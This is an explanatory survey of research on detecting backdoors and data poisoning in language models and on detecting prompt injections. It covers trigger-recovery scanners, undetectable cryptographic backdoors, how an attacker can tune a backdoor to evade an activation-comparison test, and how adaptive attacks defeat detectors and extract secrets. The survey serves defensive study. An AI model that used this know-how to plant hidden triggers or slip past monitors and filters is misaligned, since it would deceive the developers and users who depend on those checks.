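Outlier filters examine the documents themselves. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) mention two kinds in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Perplexity filters look for improbable text, such as a meaningless string in the middle of a sentence. Other filters record a trained model's internal activity on each training example and look for a group of examples whose activity differs from the rest.

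How well a filter works depends on what the attacker wrote. A perplexity filter should easily detect the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents. Hu and colleagues' most successful documents were ordinary prose, which would be much harder to detect this way.

A developer filtering training data can tolerate many false positives, because losing 1% of a web-scale dataset does little harm. Missed poisoned documents matter more. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model and 100 were not. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 250 gets only 25 through and probably fails, but one who plants 2,500 gets 250 through. An attacker who can run the same filter could plant only documents that pass it, and would need far fewer than 2,500.

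Some poisoned data may contain nothing that a person or a filter would recognise as harmful. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that looks unrelated to the trait. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to choose cats.

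This works only if the teacher and the student started from the same pre-trained weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) discusses one hypothesis, that tokens are entangled within a model, so that making certain numbers more probable also makes "cat" more probable. A model with different weights would have different entanglements, which would explain why the starting weights must match. This requirement also limits who could use the effect in an attack. Someone who supplies fine-tuning data for a popular open model can generate the data with that same model, but someone who plants text on the web for a future model to learn from has no copy of that model's weights.

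Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of that addition. The trait passed best at middling ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same limits apply.

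Subliminal learning would therefore be an unreliable tool for an attacker at present. But it shows that a developer cannot prove a dataset safe by reading it, because whether those numbers have any effect depends on the model trained on them.

### Testing the finished model

Suppose a trigger occurs in a share *q* of ordinary prompts. A single prompt lacks it with probability 1 − *q*, so *m* independent test prompts all lack it with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. The chance that at least one test prompt contains the trigger is:

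1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000 and the developer tries 10,000 prompts, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is about 10%. The developer would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If the backdoor works only half the time, or the developer recognises only half of the insecure code it produces, the chance of finding the backdoor in 10,000 prompts falls to about 5%.

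The tester's task can be harder than these figures imply, because an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary prompts. The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle in which participants had to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights. One participant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, lists random prompting among the approaches that did not quite work.

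Some triggers cannot occur in a chat test. Matsuoka points out that a trigger could be the name of a connected tool, a particular set of permissions or a state that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore does not establish that the same model is safe inside an agent. The backdoors in *SilentCall*, for example, affected tool calls, which a model without tools would not normally make.

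Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, which helps the tester by raising the effective value of *q*. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored models random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, though some larger models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. An attacker can reduce a backdoor's response to inexact triggers by adding near misses with normal answers to the poisoned data, and later clean training can also reduce it.

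False beliefs should be easier to find than backdoors because they need no trigger, but standard benchmarks can still miss them. For example, if a model has learned one false claim about a drug, and one medical question in 5,000 concerns that drug, a 1,000-question medical test has an 18% chance of including such a question. Even then, one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

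In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced a very small part of a training dataset with medical misinformation. The poisoned models made harmful medical errors more often than clean models but scored about as well on the usual medical benchmarks. The researchers caught most of the harmful content by checking the models' statements against a database of known medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases.

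*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reaches a similar result without poisoning any data. The researchers directly altered 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. They confirmed the method on 1,025 false facts.

A fact-checking screen works better than a benchmark because it examines each claim instead of averaging over many answers. It can also run while the model is in use, on questions the developer did not think to ask. However, it needs a reliable list of facts about the subject. Medicine has such lists, but no comparable list could tell a developer whether a coding agent should download a particular program.

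### Recovering a trigger from the model

A tester who cannot guess the trigger may be able to extract it from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner based on the observation that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger, and it runs the model without training it further.

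1. **Extracting training text.** In a chat model's training examples, a special marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including this marker, with no user message after it, and the model fills in a message of its own, often one it has memorised. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. In the main experiment, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the family of models.

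2. **Finding repeated fragments.** The scanner removes duplicates, groups texts that share short runs of characters, and keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments and passes on those from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

3. **Scoring the fragments.** The scanner cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each one in front of some ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.

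4. **Testing the best candidates.** The scanner takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the model's processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. A trigger also tends to make the output more predictable, because the model switches to the attacker's chosen response, and it makes the model's usual answer less probable. For a candidate *x*, the scanner averages this quantity over the prompts:

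*L*(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

Here *A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, *H* is the uncertainty of the output, and *D* is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, adjusted for the size of its vocabulary. A real trigger should make all three low. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each measurement.

The main experiment used backdoors that made a model repeat one fixed, hateful sentence. In the fourth step, the scanner asked 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A triggered model repeats itself instead of giving 24 different answers, so the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger raised the similarity of its answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

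The scanner found 36 of the 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It also found more poisoned models than two earlier scanners in every model family where the researchers could compare them. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments that the second step selected. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of the hateful sentence, which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger.

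Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. Anyone scanning a public collection of models would need a rate much lower than 20%. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored and the false-positive rate were 1%, the scanner would produce about 11 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

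The evidence that the scanner works is weaker for backdoors that make a model write insecure code. The scanner found five of six such models, but it used different constants in the third step and a different test in the fourth. That test flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the share of the model's code that had security flaws. The researchers did not report clean models' results on the test, so its false-positive rate is unknown. Microsoft describes open-ended behaviour of this kind as more challenging and says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

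The two tests also weaken the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. The first three steps can list candidates without that knowledge, but for the fourth step somebody has to decide what change in behaviour to measure. A trigger that makes an agent send files to a stranger might not affect the similarity of its answers to simple questions or the quality of its code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could design further tests.

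Relying on memorisation is another possible weak point. In the fixed-sentence experiment, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, far more than an attacker could expect to control in most settings. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the idea on a model with the trigger in only about 5% of its training examples. The trigger was any message expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, and the model responded with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. They drew 512 samples from the model without giving it a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

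The researchers tested a reduced version of Microsoft's scanner. They sampled with one setting instead of 510, stopped each sample after 30 tokens and skipped the later steps. But those steps would probably have worked poorly too, because they look for a repeated string and this trigger can take any wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could use one that varies with context.

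### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method does not depend on memorised text. It needs a second model that the tester believes to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect. The tester fine-tunes this trusted model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is the list of numbers that represents the last token of prompt *x* at layer *l*, the training minimises:

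Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ^trusted(*x*) − *h*ₗ^suspect(*x*)‖²

averaged over the prompts. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary text. It does not learn to imitate the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks these by how much the two models' activity differs.

The difference is also large for prompts that only resemble the trigger, so the tester doesn't have to guess it exactly. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that mentioned the books without any obsession scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored about three. Neither group would set off the backdoor, but a tester could combine the two results to narrow the search for the trigger.

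In all eight backdoored models tested with Haselhorst and colleagues' method, the real triggers stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations. Microsoft had also scanned one of the eight, a published model whose trigger was a fixed marker containing the word "deployment". Microsoft's scanner reconstructed that trigger almost exactly. Haselhorst and colleagues' method ranked prompts about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. Microsoft's result is more precise, but the other method could also find triggers defined by meaning rather than fixed wording.

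The method has several limitations. The researchers had an AI model write the 518 groups without telling it about any backdoor, but they asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which made success more likely. If a trigger is a random string, there are no related prompts to find. When the trusted model came from a different family, the triggers' scores for two of the backdoors fell from between 7 and 10 standard deviations to between 3 and 4. The researchers tested only suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Because the method ranks the groups, one always comes first, even if the model is clean, so a person has to judge whether the top groups suggest a backdoor.

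Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, the attacker adds a penalty that keeps the model's activity close to the trusted model's on ordinary prompts and near misses.

| Strength of the penalty | Share of triggers that worked | Rank of the group mentioning Harry Potter (of 518) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
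| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

At a strength of 10, the backdoor still worked almost half the time, and the telltale group had fallen to 31st place, where a busy tester might not reach it. Many attackers would accept those odds, especially if they could use the trigger more than once. The figures therefore support a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that the attacker cannot hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. The experiment covered only one backdoor, and the researchers call this analysis preliminary.

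The two methods could also work together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored their 512 samples by the difference between the models, the sample about Harry Potter ranked second.

Other researchers have found clear signs of backdoors inside models, but only when they already knew the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses patterns in the internal activity of models with 1 and 8 billion weights to separate prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a model of 360 million weights before and after poisoned fine-tuning and found an internal pattern that flagged a quarter of the triggered prompts and no others. A quarter was the most it could flag, because 500 of the 2,500 test prompts contained the trigger and Kumar counted the pattern as active only on the 125 prompts (5%) where it was strongest. But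 Kumar chose the pattern by checking which one best matched the triggered prompts, which a tester facing an unknown backdoor cannot do.

Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger with a recognisable meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded on simple backdoors made for the study but failed in more realistic settings.

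### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These methods might improve, but there are backdoors that no practical test could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can test the model on as many real applications as it likes and will find it accurate.

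Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways to plant a backdoor in a model. The first works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The altered model checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid signature and changes its answer if they do. A tester who can only send the model inputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, because that would require forging a signature. A tester who can read the model's code or weights might notice that it contains a signature check.

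The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses at the start. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, even if the attacker reveals those numbers.

Both proofs depend on the tester using only methods whose running time grows moderately with the size of the model, since unlimited computation could reveal the backdoor. They also depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers rely on. Most researchers believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. The second construction covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, so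 it does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a modern language model.

For data poisoning, the most important assumption is that the attacker trains the model. Someone who only plants text on web pages cannot choose the developer's random numbers or insert a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable, because existing defences can find statistical traces of them.

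Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't use poisoned labels to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples. The attacker labels *m* examples by whether they contain the trigger and trains a model on them. If the attack succeeds, the model produces the harmful output when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise, with an error rate of at most ε. The model has therefore learned to recognise the trigger from *m* labelled examples. A defender who has *m* such examples can run the same training and get a trigger detector with the same error rate.

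Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger was a large number at a secret position. The attacker's models learned to recognise it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models did no better than guessing.

The proof doesn't help a company that has just downloaded a model, because the company has no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko says that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. In another experiment, the defender obtained examples by searching the backdoored model for inputs that produced the attacker's fixed output. This worked when the trigger required up to eight strings to be present together, but most attempts failed with ten. The defender also had to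 know the harmful output already. The result is most useful after an incident, when an investigator has some triggered inputs and wants to block the rest.

A buyer may still be able to prevent or disable a backdoor that cannot be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it ran an agreed algorithm correctly, using random numbers from the buyer. This would rule out their second construction, but it takes much more computation than ordinary training and works only if the buyer knows which algorithm and data to specify. Training the model a little further is less promising, because the researchers show that signature backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

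## Can injected instructions be recognised in the text itself?

An injected instruction has to appear somewhere in the text the model reads, unlike a backdoor, which can stay hidden in the model's weights. A company can therefore run a detector on emails, web pages and documents before its model reads them, and withhold any that the detector flags.

### Phrase lists

The simplest detector checks text against a list of phrases common in attacks, much as a malware scanner checks files against known signatures. Malware signatures work because copies of the same program contain the same bytes, but an instruction to a language model has no fixed form. The model responds to what a sentence means, so an attacker can reword the instruction in many ways that are not on the list and that the model may still follow.

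*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a set of phrase rules alongside several more advanced detectors. In the main test, the rules caught 3.5% of attacks and flagged no harmless text. But they flagged 22.9% of a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security and similar subjects. People who write about prompt injection use many of the same words as people who attempt it, which is also why most of the pages that matched Google's phrase search were harmless.

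### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is usually a small language model fine-tuned on examples labelled as attacks or harmless text. It gives each text a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the company blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier learns from many examples, it can recognise wordings that aren't on any list.

The best classifier that Shire and Kim trained caught more than 95% of each of six types of attack and flagged about 1% of harmless inputs when tested on new examples from the same sources as its training data. But it flagged 31% of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections of conversations. Raising the threshold would have helped little, because in one training run about a third of these prompts scored 0.9 or more. Training on additional harmless prompts that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the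 researchers had written, but not on those from the public collections.

Shire and Kim suspect that such classifiers learn the vocabulary and format of attacks instead of recognising an attempt to take control, though they did not test this directly. Results on *NotInject*, a set of harmless prompts that contain suspicious words, give this some support. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one classifier's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% on prompts with one suspicious word to 10.6% on prompts with three. Another detector flagged none of the prompts, so the problem is avoidable.

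Ready-made classifiers can miss most injections or flag most harmless text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares two classifiers built from the same underlying model. One flagged 4.2% of harmless text but caught only 8% of indirect injections. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless text, so a company that used it would block most of its own documents.

In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 47,611 examples from four collections. The test included two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely available classifier. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless inputs, both sizes caught about 1% of attacks, no better than flagging inputs at random. At the default threshold, both missed more than 90% of attacks. The larger one gave the attacks it missed an average score of 0.01, so a company could not have found them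 by reviewing uncertain cases. About three-quarters of the examples came from one collection of indirect injections, so the results mostly reflect performance on that collection.

### A second model as judge

A company can also use a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text contains an injection. The model receives the text and a prompt describing what to look for, and outputs a verdict, often with a probability and a reason. If it also receives the user's request, it can assess whether an instruction in the text fits that request. For example, "Pay this invoice" is harmless in an email if the user has asked the agent to pay the invoice.

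Lan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a judge. At its default setting, it caught 83% of attacks but also flagged 13% of harmless inputs. When they limited it to flagging 1% of harmless inputs, it caught 8.4% of attacks. Jev, a model trained to give probabilities for automated decisions, had the best result at that false-positive rate, catching 12.5%. The judge took 3.9 seconds per input on average, compared with about 44 milliseconds for the larger Prompt Guard model. Checking a million documents one after another would take about 45 days with the judge and 12 hours with Prompt Guard.

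A judge's performance can depend heavily on its prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the same judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four prompts it received. Its false-positive rate was 1.4% with the prompt that caught the fewest injections and 18.9% with the one that caught the most, so part of the difference came from how readily each prompt led it to flag text as an injection.

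Injections are also harder to find in long documents, where one malicious sentence may be surrounded by thousands of harmless ones. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) first estimates which passages most influenced the agent's proposed action. A judge then receives only those passages, together with the user's task, the action and a list of written rules. Under one rule, an instruction needed for the user's task is not an injection. The judge outputs a short explanation, a verdict and, if it finds an injection, the offending text, so an analyst can check the decision without reading the whole document.

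In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools, this method cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 73% to 71%. An earlier Prompt Guard classifier left the attack success rate at 13% and cut completed tasks to 40%. On long government reports, one kind of attack succeeded 86% of the time both with that classifier and with no defence, but 6% of the time with AgentWatcher. Other detectors, such as the one in *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), examine the model's internal activity instead of the text.

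### Comparing a tool's description with its code

A poisoned tool description is especially hard to judge by its wording, because legitimate descriptions are also full of instructions. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, November 2026) compares the description with the tool's code instead. A language model summarises what the code does, compares the summary with the description, and outputs whether they match, with a reason if they don't. For example, if a tool's code only reports the current folder but its description tells the agent to write a file first, the two do not match.

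The researchers tested the method on 503 tools, 377 of which had poisoned descriptions. It classified 93.8% correctly, missing 3.5% of the poisoned tools and flagging 12.7% of the harmless ones. Labelling every tool as poisoned would have scored 75%. A judge that read only the descriptions scored 77.1%, because it flagged 91.3% of the harmless tools. A perplexity filter missed all the poisoned descriptions because they were in fluent English.

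Most of the method's false alarms came from harmless descriptions of features that the simplified test code did not fully implement. Accuracy also depended on the model, falling to 23.1% with an older, smaller one. In two cases the injected text disrupted the checking model, and it returned no usable answer. Unlike a phrase list, any judge built from a language model can fail in this way.

The comparison requires the tool's source code, which companies that run tools on their own servers may not share. Song and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had changed only the description. If the code does the harmful thing described, the two match and the tool passes.

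### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

Most of these tests contained far more attacks than a company would receive. To see why this matters, let *I* mean that a document contains an injection and *A* that the detector raises an alarm. There are two ways to write the probability that both are true:

P(*A*) × P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*)

An alarm can come from an injected document or a harmless one, so:

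P(*A*) = P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) × P(*A* | not *I*)

Dividing the first equation by P(*A*) gives Bayes' rule:

P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) × P(*A* | not *I*)]

The left side is precision. On the right, P(*A* | *I*) is the detection rate, P(*A* | not *I*) is the false-positive rate, and P(*I*) is the base rate, the share of all documents that contain an injection.

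Suppose a company checks a million documents, 100 of which contain injections, with a detector that finds 95% of injections and flags 0.1% of harmless documents. It will raise 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, for a precision of about 9%. The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

| Injections per million documents | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
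| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that found all 100 injections would still have a precision of only 9%. Cutting that rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 49%. When attacks are rare, a company therefore gains much more precision from fewer false alarms than from a higher detection rate.

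Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to conventional intrusions. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small computer site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

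Axelsson's expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, also cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

The lowest row of the table may be realistic for web pages, since Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injected instructions on about 8 of every million. A company that criminals target by email may face a higher rate. The false-positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic compared with the rates of the detectors above. At the roughly 1.2% that Shire and Kim's best classifier achieved on familiar kinds of text, a million documents would produce about 12,000 false alarms. If one tool in 100 were poisoned, the tool-description method would have a precision of about 7%.

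A detector can score well on AUROC, a common summary measure, and still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that read the record of an agent's run. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless run about 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision (the share of flagged runs that were attacks) was 7.6% when 2% of all runs were attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% were. AUROC does not reflect this drop because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

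How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If software simply withholds the flagged document, a false alarm may do little harm. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an agent that reads 50 harmless documents for a task has about a 5% chance of losing at least one. At 1.2%, the chance is about 45%, which could make the agent noticeably worse at its job. If a person has to investigate each alarm, even the lower rate produces about 1,000 wasted investigations per million documents.

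A company could screen documents with a lightweight classifier first and send only the flagged ones to a judge. In the example with 100 injections, suppose the judge confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain, for a precision of about 90%. This assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes, but both might wrongly flag an article about prompt injection.

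Lan and colleagues tested a related arrangement, in which the judge reviewed the inputs that a first detector found most uncertain. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, they had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to the judge, and the combined system still flagged 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. They had set the judge to put catching attacks far ahead of avoiding false alarms, so a different setting might have worked better. But the first detector had confidently misclassified so many attacks that its uncertainty was a poor indicator of which inputs needed review.

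### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most tests of detectors use fixed attacks, which are written without seeing how the detector responds. Detectors can perform much worse against an adaptive attacker, who uses those responses to revise the attack.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences, including two classifiers. It reports the success rate of the strongest attack against each defence, averaged across the defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another model it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

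Some of the increase between these averages may reflect test cases that were easier to attack. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computation, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose because the model was vulnerable to them. He and colleagues argue that the defences failed because they looked for text resembling known injections, instead of checking whether the agent's next action served the user's task. Their method trains the agent to make that check, and every adaptive attack they tried succeeded against it less than 10% of the time.

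The effect was larger when attackers had more resources. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were detectors that screened text. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth.

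Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker the detector's score after each attempt and did not try to limit how much computing it used. Their figures therefore apply to a persistent attacker with detailed feedback rather than someone who sends one email. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each.

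Many of the successful injections looked like routine business text. A detector strict enough to flag them would also have flagged many genuine messages. An adaptive attacker can exploit the base-rate problem by imitating the harmless documents a company most needs its agent to read.

Attacks on web-browsing agents gave similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested 10 set-ups for agents that work from screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's interactive elements. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average in both groups. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds of feedback, but did not have access to its weights.

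Models themselves have become harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind with separate safety classifiers switched off. They built 100 scenarios in which an injection was meant to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Sixteen AI agents shared notes as they worked on each attack, with a limit of 320 queries to the target model.

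The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attempt in 87% of scenarios during the first 150 queries and in 66% over all 320. If the chance of success per query had stayed constant, it would have resisted throughout in about 74% of scenarios. The actual figure of 66% suggests that the attackers improved as they went, although with only 100 scenarios some of the difference could be chance. Three open models resisted every attempt in only 1% of scenarios over all 320 queries.

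The attacking agents' ability also mattered. These results came from attackers that, like the target, ran on Gemini 4 Argon. In the same comparison, attackers running on three weaker Gemini models found no successful injection against Argon in the first 150 queries. The requested actions were mostly harmless in themselves, so the target had less reason to be suspicious than if it had been asked to steal a file. The percentages therefore measure how well a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, not how often it would help with a theft.

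Kurakin and colleagues also attacked an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's external defences switched on, and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. This rate is much lower than in the experiments without those defences, but the scenarios, the attacker and the number of queries also differed, so the comparison does not show how much the defences contributed.

### Filtering known secrets from the output

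A detector can also examine what a model writes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports such a test. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in a model's system prompt and had a second model try to extract them by chatting with it. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and revised its approach after each round.

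Five of the defences failed when the researchers tested them alone. The first to fail, which combined a phrase filter with a model that screened the attacker's messages, lasted 39 rounds, and the last lasted 277. Another defence, an output filter written in ordinary application code, blocked any response containing text from the system prompt. It let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks.

This result partly reflects how the researchers defined a leak. The filter blocked responses that contained certain strings, and the scoring program counted a leak only when it found such strings in a response. Both could have missed a secret revealed in an altered form, so the count of zero leaks shows only that the filter reliably blocked the strings it was written to block.

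The test also gives some support to combining defences. When Deep and colleagues used all the other defences together without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was too low for any response to have contained a complete secret. They work partly for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such systems, and their paper recommends those tools. But the case for enforcing limits in ordinary code does not depend on their product, because instructions that make a model reveal a token do not change how a string comparison checks for it.

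An output filter suits known secrets because the company can list exactly what must not appear. A random 20-character token will practically never occur in a harmless response, so the false-positive rate is close to zero and precision can be high even when attacks are very rare. The filter has to cover every route by which text can leave, including replies, tool calls and image addresses. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts where possible, which removes the need to filter them.

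No such list exists for most other harms. In EchoLeak, the sensitive text could come from any document the employee could read, and the company could not block all of it without making Copilot useless. When an injection makes a CV screener approve the wrong candidate, the harmful output is a single word that the screener also writes for good candidates. A slanted summary or an instruction to pay the wrong supplier may also contain nothing forbidden. To recognise these outputs as harmful, a detector would need the correct output to compare them with.

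### Do detectors still raise an attacker's costs?

A detector that misses some attacks can still be useful, because it can make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues accept this, noting that detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, an undefended model revealed its entire system prompt almost immediately. Of the five defences that failed, the weakest lasted for about 390 attempts and the strongest for about 2,770. Most of the instructions planted on web pages also come from a few dozen templates, and even a phrase list could catch exact copies.

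However, an attacker may have to pay the extra cost only once. If developing an attack costs *C*, and each of *N* targets yields a value *V* with probability *s*, the expected profit is *NsV* − *C*. A detector raises *C* by forcing the attacker to experiment. Once the attacker finds text that gets past it, the same text may work on other companies that use the same detector, which would make *C* small compared with the total gain. Zhang and colleagues found that successful attacks on one web agent also worked unchanged on others. If each attempt cost 10 cents, 2,770 attempts would cost $277, far less than the $88,000 requested in the fake invoices that Sublime Security found.

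The argument that detection makes attacks take more effort is stronger when the defender responds to failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of causing an alarm that ends the attacker's access. Only about 8% of attackers could make 50 attempts without losing access. If the detector only blocks the text and lets the attacker continue, every failure helps the attacker improve the next attempt.

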